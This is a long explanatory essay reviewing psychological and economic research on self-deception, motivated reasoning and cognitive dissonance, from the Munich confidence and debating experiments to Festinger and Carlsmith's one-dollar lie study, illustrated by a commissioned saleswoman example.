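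Given this choice, the essay-first group picked questions of which they had answered 80% correctly, compared with 67% for the estimate-first group. The essay-first group had also answered about 80% of the whole test correctly, so their feedback was representative. The estimate-first group chose questions that were harder than the test as a whole, perhaps to check answers they were unsure of. However, when Soldà and colleagues repeated this version with 100 students in an Australian laboratory, the essay-first group chose questions that made them look 12 percentage points better than they were, while the estimate-first group chose questions that made them look about 5 points worse.

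Across the whole online experiment, the essay-first group (the persuaders) thought they had answered 23.2 questions correctly and the estimate-first group 22.5, although their real scores were almost the same. Both groups underestimated their scores, the persuaders by 0.6 of a question and the others by 1.4, so the motive to persuade made these estimates more accurate. But it made people less accurate about their rank, which both groups overestimated, the persuaders by 4 percentage points more. In the laboratory, the persuaders overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions and the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

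Soldà and her co-authors attribute the higher estimates to expecting to persuade. However, the persuaders gave their estimates after writing the essay, so they may have become more confident because they had just spent several minutes arguing that they had done well. This explanation differs from Trivers's.

Experiments on paid advice come closer to the saleswoman's situation. Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2020) varied when 900 online advisers learned which of two investments would earn them a commission. Advisers who learned this before reviewing the investments were 34 percentage points more likely to think their client would prefer the one that paid them than advisers who learned it afterwards. This matches the prediction that the saleswoman would read the report more favourably if she already knew about her commission. In an experiment by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche (2017) with 99 people,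 advisers who had earned a commission for recommending an investment were also 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They were risking their own money, so they were probably not just pretending to favour it, although some may have wanted to act consistently with their advice.

### Debaters who argue an assigned side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. Most real persuaders are hard to study because their existing beliefs may have led them to choose their side. At debating competitions, the organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, and the teams have 15 minutes to prepare.

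The 473 debaters answered private questions after preparing and again after the debate. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. A high percentage would help the team proposing the motion. Debaters also estimated the chance that proposing teams would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic. The researchers offered prizes for accurate estimates.

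Just before speaking, debaters on the proposing side rated facts that favored their side as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chances in other rooms 6 points higher. The two sides' gifts to charity did not clearly differ. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not bring the debaters together. Afterward, the gap in factual beliefs was 5 points, the gap in confidence was 8, and a small gap in giving had appeared. At the two online competitions, most of the factual gap remained the next day.

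These figures are differences between two groups that moved in opposite directions. Adjudicators, who had no side to defend, gave answers between the two, so the average debater moved only three or four points. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 did not clearly change the shift, even though at the higher prize the debaters' answers earned them about €2 less on average than the adjudicators' answers would have. The effect is also known among debaters. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked the adjudicators to predict it, they guessed a gap of 10 points in factual beliefs and 8 in confidence at competitions where the true gaps were 8 and 7.

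To compare the experiments, the table divides each shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| Experiment | Participants | What they privately judged | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both rounds | 688 in a laboratory | Chance of a top-two score | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues, first study | 600 online | Number of correct answers | 0.11 |
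| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 debaters | Facts that help one side | 0.26 |
| | | Their side's chances in other rooms | 0.23 |
| | | Division of money between charities | 0.05 |

Seven earlier laboratory studies of bargaining and advice, including the first two in the table, found much larger shifts, averaging 0.87. Schwardmann and his co-authors suspect that researchers chose topics on which people were easily swayed, and that journals preferred striking results. They knew of only one exact replication, of a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues. In that experiment, pairs of people argued opposite sides of an invented lawsuit, and those who knew their sides before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated it in 2019 and found effects about half as large. The first part of the theory therefore has fair support, but the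 typical shift is probably small.

### Whether believers persuade better

The Munich experiment also tested the second part of the theory. Schwardmann and van der Weele changed people's confidence at random, because confident people may also be better looking or more outgoing than unconfident ones. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball drawn by computer from one of two virtual urns. The urn for contestants in the top two held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and the urn for everyone else held 5 black and 15 red. A black ball therefore suggested a place in the top two, but each contestant had a one-in-four chance of seeing the misleading colour. Two people with equally good results could enter the interviews with different beliefs through luck alone.

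Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, the percentage chance that he or she was in the top two. The employer looked at the contestant for a few seconds and wrote down an estimate of that chance, with money for accuracy. Among contestants with the same real result, those who had seen a black ball received estimates 5.7 points higher. From this, Schwardmann and van der Weele calculated that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points. The figure was still 0.29 after they allowed for the percentage the contestant announced, so employers seem to have responded to something in the contestant's face, voice or posture.

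This is the best evidence that private belief persuades, because contestants were limited to a single fixed sentence and could not offer better arguments. But contestants who had just received good news may also have been more cheerful, and employers may have rewarded that instead of the belief. The extra confidence also came from a ball, not from self-deception. Someone who believes a misleading black ball has made an honest mistake, so the result shows only how such a belief helps a person who already holds it.

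Multiplying the two Munich results gives a rough idea of how much persuaders would gain from self-deception. The prospect of an interview raised confidence by 4.2 points in the first round and 6.4 in the second. With each point of confidence adding 0.32 points to an employer's estimate, these increases would raise the estimate by between 1.3 and 2.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. The theory predicts that sincere confidence should help more against such listeners. Instead, these employers did not respond to private confidence at all, and were better at recognising who had done well. This appears to count against the theory, but by chance very few contestants in these sessions saw a misleading ball. That made it almost impossible to separate confidence from ability in the part of the experiment that could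 have been most informative about lie detection.

The essay experiments test a different route to persuasion, because readers cannot see a writer's nervous face. If believers write more persuasive essays, the reason must be in the text. Mark's admirers may have persuaded readers because they were sincere or because they had only his good deeds in mind when they wrote. The theory allows for both, since von Hippel and Trivers count avoiding unwelcome facts as self-deception. But only sincerity would help a writer who already knows those facts.

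In the online study by Soldà and colleagues, readers thought that the essay-first group had answered 22.4 questions correctly and the estimate-first group 21.8. The readers did not find the essay-first group's essays noticeably more convincing. We can attribute the difference in estimates to confidence only if we assume that the order of the tasks affected the essays in no other way. Soldà and her co-authors call this assumption restrictive. It could be wrong, because the estimate-first group had just written down an honest figure and may have felt bound by it when they wrote their essays.

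Adjudicators at the debates gave slightly higher marks to speakers who already believed in their assigned side, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The most successful debaters shifted their factual beliefs less than half as much as the others, although they became just as overconfident about their side's chances. Evidently people can argue very well for something without coming to believe the factual claims that support it. Trained adjudicators may be unusual listeners, though, since their job is to mark the arguments and they know that the speakers didn't choose their sides.

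Outside the laboratory, von Hippel and other colleagues followed nearly 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. According to Scientific American, boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance, which counts against the idea that people overrate themselves because it keeps them happy or motivated. Popularity is closer to the social rewards Trivers had in mind than a €15 prize is. But the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so something else about the boys who overrated their athletic ability may have made them popular.

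### Memory, status and mental effort

Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang (2014) studied people who knew the truth, whereas the persuaders in most of these experiments never knew it for certain. They reasoned that self-deception should be stronger when the listener has high status, because such a listener is more likely to catch a liar and more able to punish one. In their account, the liar temporarily loses conscious access to the truth and recovers it when the deception is over. They reported that people deceived themselves more when facing high-status listeners.

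Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of memory test in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*. They showed 100 Chinese students 60 words and told them to hide half of the words later, either from a teacher or from another student. Before the deception, some students saw the first character of each word and quickly wrote whatever completion came to mind, then marked the words they recognised from the list. Those preparing to deceive a teacher produced an average of 5.4 of the words they had to hide, compared with 7.4 for those preparing to deceive another student. When the researchers announced that no deception was needed, the students who had been preparing to deceive a teacher recovered more of the missing words.

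Lu and Chang's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not amount to believing a lie. When students deliberately tried to remember the words, it made no difference whom they planned to deceive. A saleswoman who could still recall the 60% whenever she tried would still know the truth. Students preparing to keep words from a teacher may also have held them back out of caution when writing quickly.

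In another experiment, Jian and her co-authors gave 83 students a short quiz to test the claim that self-deception saves effort. One group could see the answers at the bottom of the page and then predicted their scores on a second quiz without answers. They expected to do much better than a control group that saw no answers, as if they took credit for what they had copied. Another group could see the answers and later marked their own work, believing that nobody would check it. On a scale of mental effort, this group scored 62, the group with inflated predictions 34 and the control group 29.

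Jian and colleagues concluded that deceiving oneself is less tiring than deceiving others. But the groups did different things, and the students who marked their own work had an extra task and a temptation to cheat, either of which could have made the session feel harder. Their experiment with words does not settle the matter. Students preparing to deceive a teacher reported less effort than those preparing to deceive a student (34 versus 58), which fits the theory, but in one passage Jian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

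In the last experiment, 120 students memorised either a hard or an easy string of digits and then took the quizzes. Those who had seen answers overestimated their next score by 47 points if they had the hard string and 31 if they had the easy one. Jian and her co-authors interpreted this as a sign that tired minds turn to self-deception. However, their averages imply that the hard string also added about 10 points to the error of students who had seen no answers and so had no copied success to explain away. Much of the effect may be that people judge themselves less accurately while they are remembering digits.

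### Whether inflated confidence is a believed lie

A Munich contestant whose private belief moved from 58% to 62% was unsure of her result to begin with, and her belief moved before she spoke, so she had not told a lie and then come to believe it. Of the four outcomes that people call believing one's own lie, hers is inflated confidence. The same is true of the essay writers. The debaters did not lie either, because everyone in the room knew that the organisers had chosen their sides.

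The experiments therefore fit the biased-processing view. These results can be explained without a hidden true belief, except perhaps in the studies of word memory. The experiments are more informative about a seller who has no clear figure than about one who has read "60%" in a sound report, because a motive that can move an uncertain estimate by a few points may have no effect on a number the seller clearly remembers.

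Trivers's explanation also has difficulty with the debates. Debaters are not hiding a deception that nervousness could reveal, yet their beliefs shifted about as much as those of the Munich contestants. A supporter of Trivers can reply that an evolved habit may operate even when there is nothing to hide, but then the shift is not specific to deception.

Some evidence suggests that choosing to deceive affects self-deception. In *The Influence of Moral Standards on Self-Deception in Deceptive Behavior*, a Chinese study from 2025, people stated probabilities after deciding whether to cheat. A later lottery task measured their real beliefs about those probabilities. After cheating, people stated lower probabilities than they really believed, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of false belief. There was no gap when the host ordered people to deceive. This would make sense if people distort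 the facts to excuse themselves, since someone who obeys an order already has an excuse. It fits the conscience-based account of McKay and colleagues better than Trivers's, because a person lying under orders needs to be just as convincing. But if the lottery revealed people's real beliefs, the gap could equally mean that they were offering an excuse they did not believe.

### Mercier's doubts and the step to evolution

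When the first of these results appeared, Hugo Mercier was not persuaded. He told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, and that the term "self-deception" is misleading because no part of a person deliberately fools another part. Trivers and von Hippel disagreed with him on both points. The experiments can't settle the first point because the Munich contestants never met their employers again, whereas a real employee who oversells herself has to do the job afterwards. The dispute over the term matters less, because most of the findings would stand even if the researchers had called them motivated bias.

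Mercier's rival explanation, that such biases are by-products, rests on an argument he made with Dan Sperber that people's ability to reason evolved for producing arguments. On this view, someone with a side to defend thinks of more arguments for it, and then finds the case stronger because she has heard mostly her own side. The debating study began partly as a test of this idea, according to *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020).

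The debaters did behave this way, thinking of almost one more argument on average for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Something else must explain most of the shift in factual beliefs. Wanting one's side to be right is an obvious candidate, though counting arguments may also miss how long a debater thought about each one. The researchers accept that their experiment cannot distinguish between Mercier's explanation and Trivers's.

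Comparing face-to-face persuaders with anonymous writers might distinguish between the two theories. If both groups prepare the same arguments, only Trivers's theory predicts a larger shift among the face-to-face persuaders. The shift was larger in Munich (0.31 standard deviations) than among the online essay writers (0.11), but the two experiments also differed in their tests, payments and timing, and the Munich contestants had no arguments to prepare. A fair comparison would give everyone the same test and prize, and change only whether they expected to be seen.

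Even if such an experiment clearly supported Trivers, it would not establish his evolutionary claim. People could learn from job interviews or school that confidence helps, and adjust their beliefs without having inherited any special tendency to do so. The finding that Munich contestants' beliefs shifted more if they expected confidence to help fits learning as well as it fits natural selection. Evidence from young children and from very different societies would help to separate the two explanations. So would evidence that self-deceivers gain more over a lifetime than they lose, since the experiments measure only whether a false belief helps someone win a small prize the same afternoon.

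## Motivated reasoning: how a wanted conclusion shapes search, judgement and recall

The Munich contestants and the debaters shifted their beliefs in the direction that suited them. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which wanting a particular conclusion shapes how a person looks for and weighs evidence. What they stood to gain does not explain how their beliefs changed, because nobody can simply decide to think that a filter works.

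### Building a case for the wanted conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. A hospital buyer comparing water filters has mainly an accuracy goal, while a saleswoman on commission has a directional one. Many people have both. The saleswoman would like the filter to be good, but she would also like to know if selling it could get her sued.

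Accuracy goals make people think harder. In a simulated murder trial that Philip Tetlock ran in 1983, people who were told before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict to others were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. Telling people afterwards made no difference. Wanting to be accurate can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify a prediction let irrelevant details influence it more, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

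Kunda argued that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits." In her account, people with a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, use the same mental processes as anyone else but pick the memories and rules most likely to lead to that conclusion. They then try to build a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot.

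An experiment by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong, also from 1990, illustrates both the bias and its limit. They led some extraverts and introverts to think that extraversion helps people succeed, and others to think that introversion does. Extraverts and introverts alike rated themselves as more extraverted when extraversion was the desirable trait, but the extraverts' ratings remained far higher than the introverts' in both conditions. In related studies, people who had learned to value introversion recalled more memories of behaving in an introverted way, and did so faster. People seem to have searched their memories for evidence of the desirable trait and found some, but not enough to overturn what they knew about themselves.

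If people need material to build a case for the conclusion they want, they should be more biased when they have more material or when the question is vague. David Dunning and colleagues found in 1989 that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on well-defined ones, and that the tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a definition. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate a wage dispute and found that extra background information made the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving.

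Kunda thought that people do not notice any of this and consider themselves objective because they have reasons for their beliefs. The title of a later paper, Cusimano and Lombrozo's *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), describes an exception. Someone who thinks loyalty requires him to believe a friend's story may know that he is being partial and approve of it. The saleswoman cannot justify her bias this way when her motive is a commission, so she has more reason to avoid recognizing it.

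Kunda's account fits the biased-processing view well, because all it needs is a search that turns up some facts and misses others.

### Deciding when to stop looking

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people examine bad news for longer than good news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how the researchers told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

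Everyone therefore saw the same blank strip, but it was good news for one group and bad news for the other. The group that got bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again. They were still willing to believe the result, but wanted more evidence first. By contrast, the writers who stopped watching videos of Mark once they had seen enough good behaviour accepted a welcome impression on little evidence.

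### Judging the evidence

People can also read evidence on both sides and judge it unevenly. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, chose 48 students with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two fictional studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that the quality of the methods could not explain a difference in how the two sides judged the studies.

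Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. Lord and his co-authors concluded that mixed evidence can drive people further apart.

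The uneven ratings appeared again when Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people, with differences of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. The two groups also said that they had moved further apart. But Guess and Coppock don't accept that mixed evidence caused this, because everyone in the original design saw both studies and then described their own change. When they instead assigned people at random to see different amounts of evidence on each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they saw. The 1979 experiment had hinted at this. Both groups said they had moved slightly in favour of the death penalty after reading only the result of the study that found deterrence, and against it after reading the other study's result. They moved apart once they had read the methods and criticisms, which gave them details to dispute.

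Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that people's views only occasionally become more extreme after they read mixed evidence. So although people readily find fault with unwelcome evidence, it usually still shifts their views slightly toward the conclusion it supports.

### Remembering what one did

The saleswoman's lie is harder to explain because she has already accepted the unwelcome fact, so the bias may have to act on her memory. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,190 people that tested whether memory can change in this way. Participants decided five times how to split a sum of money, each time with a different anonymous partner. After a few minutes on other tasks, they had to recall, without warning, the average percentage they had given away, and they earned a bonus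 for accuracy.

In four of the experiments, participants also said what split they considered fair. Those who had given less than this recalled giving more than they had. Those who had met their own standard showed no such bias, even if the standard was low and they had given little. The bias therefore seems to come from falling short of one's own standard rather than from stinginess.

The bias was 0.54 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.30 in the third, in which every percentage point of error cost money. These averages include many people who remembered accurately. In the third experiment, only 64 of the 143 people who had fallen short of their standard misremembered at all, and about two thirds of those 64 erred in the flattering direction. The researchers could not entirely rule out that some people remembered accurately but gave up part of the bonus to look better. They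 think this unlikely because the decisions were anonymous, and because people who cared more about making a good impression did not misremember noticeably more.

### How far a modest bias can move a belief

A small example shows how much difference such biases could make. Suppose the saleswoman starts with even odds that the filter is a good one. She then hears from two satisfied customers and two dissatisfied ones. A satisfied customer is twice as likely if the filter is good as if it is bad, so each favourable report doubles the odds. Each unfavourable one halves them. Her odds should end where they began:

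1 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 1, or a 50% chance that the filter is good.

The arithmetic is easier on a logarithmic scale, where favourable reports count +1 and unfavourable ones −1, so the four add up to zero. If she gives unfavourable reports half weight, perhaps because she suspects that those customers installed the filter badly, they count −½ each and the total is 2 − 1 = 1. Each +1 doubles the odds that the filter is good, so she now puts them at 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

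With ten reports of each kind, the same bias gives a total of 10 − 5 = 5. Her odds are now 32 to 1, a probability of 97%, although the evidence is still balanced. A biased person can thus become more certain the more she reads. But if unfavourable reports outnumber favourable ones by more than two to one, her confidence falls despite the bias, which is an example of Kunda's limit.

Forgetting evidence has the same effect as underweighting it. If the saleswoman weighs all four reports fairly but later forgets one of the dissatisfied customers, her odds are again 1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2. An observer who knows only her final belief of 67% cannot tell whether she gave the complaints too little weight or forgot one.

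Choosing when to stop reading, by contrast, can make a pleasant belief more common without making people too optimistic on average. Suppose half of all such filters are good, and she reads up to three reports but stops as soon as favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones. If she weighs what she reads correctly, she has a 61% chance of ending up thinking that the filter is probably good, compared with 50% if she always read three. On average, she still puts the chance that the filter is good at 50%, because when the early reports are bad she keeps reading and may end up very pessimistic. After three bad reports, she would put the chance at 11%. To become too optimistic on average, people also have to judge or remember the evidence unevenly.

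### Taking a side because of a role

Roles are useful for studying motive because researchers can assign them at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. Both people knew they had the same pages. Each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement while their legal costs mounted.

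Some people learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only afterwards. About 28% of the pairs who knew their sides first failed to settle, compared with 6% of the other pairs. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the researchers had expected this because reading evidence in a biased way should be easier than changing an unbiased estimate already made. Tetlock's warning about justifying a verdict had to come early for much the same reason.

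The effect of timing is less certain than those two percentages suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, counted their replication as a success despite its smaller effects, but their Bayesian analysis made it more credible that timing had no effect. They also found that how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role. If so, the bias entered while people were judging the evidence.

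In later experiments with the same lawsuit, the researchers tried to remove the bias. Telling people about the bias did not help, because they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had more success by asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case. Among the 49 pairs of business students, the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

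This suggests that people had been neglecting the weak points rather than weighing and rejecting them. But the instructions also said that judges tend to award plaintiffs less than they expect and make defendants pay more than they expect. A simpler explanation is that this hint told each side which way to adjust its prediction. The failure of the earlier warning counts against this explanation, but the experiment would have been easier to interpret without the hint.

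Legal training does little to prevent motivated reasoning. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured their own side, and it did not help to remind them that prediction requires more neutrality than advocacy.

In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (2020), Melnikoff and Strohminger tested whether being assigned an advocate's role can bias people's judgement even if they do no advocating. In the first of their ten experiments, nearly 400 people read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzlement. Some read that he had certainly stolen the money, and others that hackers had framed him. They then played his prosecutor or defender in a game that only required pressing the space bar quickly,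 with bonuses for the best players. They also read about five good deeds and five bad ones from Harrison's past, and said which came from his true self. On average, defenders attributed 3.7 good deeds and 1.9 bad ones to his true self, while prosecutors attributed 2.4 and 3.4.

Nobody can check a claim about a man's true self, so by Kunda's reasoning such a belief is easy to distort. But the bias also affected beliefs about guilt and punishment. In the last two experiments, practising lawyers who merely imagined that one party in a trade-secrets case had hired them made judgements that favoured that party, even when they could win $200 by correctly guessing what had really happened.

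### The same pattern without a wish

When Kunda wrote, critics had been arguing for fifteen years that researchers could explain all the evidence for motivated reasoning without assuming any motive. For example, people who take credit for success and blame failure on bad luck may want to feel competent, but they may instead be people who usually succeed and so reasonably find failure surprising and look for an unusual cause.

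Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand renewed this criticism in 2020, writing about political beliefs. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see evidence that favours or undermines their party's position, and attribute any difference in reactions to party loyalty. But randomising the evidence doesn't remove other differences between Republicans and Democrats, who also begin with different beliefs about the issue and trust different sources. Either of these could make them react differently.

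Prior beliefs can explain the uneven ratings in the death-penalty experiment even if the students had no preferred conclusion. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder but doesn't care whether it does. She thinks that four studies in five are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If a study finds deterrence, she should conclude that there is an 87% chance that it is sound. If it finds no deterrence, she should put that chance at only 59%. She should therefore rate the study that agrees with her as better conducted, as the students did. By the same calculation, though, the two studies should cancel out and leave her at 90%. Different prior beliefs can therefore explain the uneven ratings much more easily than they can explain people's views moving further apart, which is the part of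 the original finding that has held up least well.

The saliva test has a similar weakness. Suppose one person in twenty has the deficiency and the strip is wrong one time in ten. After a good result, a person has a 99% chance of being healthy and little reason to repeat the test. After a bad result, the chance that she has the deficiency is only 32%, so testing again would be sensible even for someone who did not care about the result.

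Motives may still play a part, but to show that they do, an experiment needs more than a difference between people who disagreed from the start.

### Separating wishes from expectations

Assigning roles at random removes much of the problem, because the two sides then begin with the same beliefs on average. In one experiment, Melnikoff and Strohminger also told everyone that face-recognition software gave a 60% chance that Harrison was the robber in a security video. A role creates a wish, but it also directs attention to particular arguments, so they had some people learn the prosecutor's rules without expecting to play. They concluded that the incentive to advocate was enough to change people's beliefs.

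Another method is to find people whose wishes and expectations differ. Before the 2016 American presidential election, many of Donald Trump's supporters expected him to lose. Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay showed voters new polling evidence and asked them again who would win. Voters changed their beliefs more when the evidence pointed to the result they wanted, whether or not they had expected it. They showed little sign of favouring evidence because it agreed with their previous belief. Tappin's later criticism is therefore of weak study designs, and he has himself found evidence of motivated reasoning with a better one.

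The economist Michael Thaler published a test of motivated reasoning in 2024. He asked Americans factual questions on political topics such as crime and immigration, and had each person give a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then told them the answer was higher or lower than their figure. This message was equally likely to come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because each person considered higher and lower equally likely, neither message should have made the source seem more honest. Yet people trusted the message more when it favoured their party. Differences in prior belief can't explain this, because each message was relative to the person's own estimate.

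The evidence is more mixed when people learn about themselves. Markus Möbius and colleagues gave students noisy signals about whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test. The students responded more to good news than to bad, much like the saleswoman in the worked example. But Alexander Coutts reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to bad news, and that the imbalance was similar on questions where they had nothing to gain or be proud of. An uneven response to evidence therefore doesn't prove a motive unless the researcher also knows how people respond when they have no stake in the answer.

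A similar problem arises in the selfish-decision experiments, because a person who has half forgotten what she gave might reasonably guess that she gave what she considers fair. If so, people who had given more than they thought fair should recall giving less than they did, but their errors went equally often in either direction. In the final experiment, Carlson and colleagues also made people carry out the splits that earlier participants had chosen freely. Those who had to repeat an ungenerous person's choices showed no clear bias in recalling them. Some people whose forced choices broke their own standard misremembered in their own favour, but only if they said they felt partly responsible. This last comparison is weaker evidence, because people who feel responsible for a forced choice may differ from others in ways that also affect memory.

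Even when a motive has been clearly shown to affect belief, it may do so through ordinary inference. In 2024 Melnikoff and Strohminger proposed that adopting a goal changes how people feel about new information, and that they then treat the feeling as evidence. A defence lawyer who is pleased to hear something good about his client may take his pleasure as a sign that the client is a good man. On this account, opposite goals could lead two people with the same prior beliefs to opposite conclusions, even if each reasons correctly from the information he has, including his feelings.

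### The saleswoman's route from 60% to 75%

The saleswoman has less room to reason her way to the conclusion she wants than most of the people in these experiments, because she read a definite figure in a sound report. She cannot easily argue that the report gave a different figure, but she can argue that it was wrong. Perhaps the laboratory used unusually dirty water, or tested a filter from an early batch. If she stops looking after finding two or three such reasons, she might arrive at 75%. She would find it much harder to justify 90%, which would explain why her private figure rose only halfway to the one in her sales pitch.

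This account predicts that she still remembers the 60%. Asked what the report said, she should give the right figure and then argue that it is too low. If she answers 75%, her memory has changed too. The selfish-decision experiments only partly support this, because the participants misremembered their own conduct, not a fact they had read. They more closely support the possibility that she might misremember her lie. If she thinks it unfair to exaggerate by 30 points, she may recall having told customers "80% or so."

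Her commission should matter too, although the replication of the bargaining experiment suggests it may make little difference whether she learns about the commission before or after reading the report. The researcher could also ask her to list the reasons for trusting the laboratory before she gives her estimate. If she had been neglecting those reasons, her estimate should fall back towards 60%.

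## Cognitive dissonance: changing an attitude to fit what one has said

In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that telling a lie can give a person a motive to believe it, even if she had no wish to believe it before. In most experiments on motivated reasoning, by contrast, people want a conclusion before they weigh the evidence, because of a role, a political party or a prize. In Festinger's theory, a cognition is anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own behaviour. When two cognitions do not fit together, she feels an unpleasant tension, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, and tries to reduce it.

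The saleswoman's claim of 90% clashes with the 60% she read in the report, and she can't take the claim back. But she can come to think better of the filter, which will make her opinion clash less with her sales talk.

### Why a small reward should change belief more than a large one

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, explained what determines the amount of dissonance. Let *D* be the combined weight of everything a person knows that clashes with her statement, and *C* the combined weight of everything that fits with it. The total dissonance then depends on

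*D* / (*D* + *C*).

Payment adds to *C*, because it is a good reason for having said something false. Suppose that the laboratory report gives the saleswoman a *D* of 6. If she earns a $2 commission on each filter, *C* might be 2, and the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If she earns $50, *C* might be 18, and the ratio falls to 6/24, or 0.25. These weights are invented, and the theory gives no method for measuring them, but it does predict that the ratio falls as payment rises. A badly paid seller can't tell herself that she lied for the money, as a well-paid one can, so she is under more pressure to decide that the filter is good.

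If the commission is too small, she will not lie and will have nothing to justify. Dissonance should therefore be greatest when the reward is barely enough to make her lie.

In 1953 Herbert Kelman had predicted that people who earn more for stating an opinion would move further towards it. He found the opposite, but more people had complied when the reward was larger, so he was comparing different kinds of people. Irving Janis and Bert King had shown that people who improvise a speech against their own view move further towards its position than people who only hear the speech or read it aloud. Janis and King thought that the speakers convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith needed an experiment that could rule out this explanation.

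### The dull task and the one-dollar lie

They recruited 71 male students at Stanford University for what they described as a study of performance. For half an hour, each student repeatedly filled a tray with 12 spools and emptied it, using one hand. For another half hour, he gave each of 48 square pegs a quarter turn, over and over. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes.

The experimenter then falsely explained that he was studying the effect of expectations. He said that a hired helper, posing as an earlier participant, told some students beforehand that the tasks were fun. In two of the three groups, he added with some embarrassment that the helper could not come that day. He offered each of these students either $1 or $20 to take the helper's place and to be on call in future. In 1959, $20 was a large sum for a few minutes' work.

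The next "participant" was a young woman who worked for the researchers. When the student praised the tasks, she said that a friend had found the experiment boring and advised her to get out of it. Most students insisted that it was really very interesting, and unlike the debaters, they were presumably lying.

Each student then saw an interviewer who was supposedly collecting opinions about experiments for the psychology department and who did not know which group he was in. Students in the control group went to this interview without having told anyone that the tasks were fun. Festinger and Carlsmith reported these average answers for the 20 students they kept in each group:

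| Question | Scale | Control | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −5 to +5 | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| How much did you learn about your abilities? | 0 to 10 | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| How scientifically important was the experiment? | 0 to 10 | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| Would you take part in a similar one? | −5 to +5 | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The $1 group scored 1.8 points higher on enjoyment than the control group and 1.4 points higher than the $20 group. Chance alone would produce gaps that large only two or three times in a hundred. The groups hardly differed in their ratings of how much they had learned, which students had not lied about. The $1 group also rated the experiment as somewhat more important, but the differences were too small to rely on. Seeing the experiment as important would be another way to reduce dissonance, because a lie told for the sake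 of science is easier to excuse.

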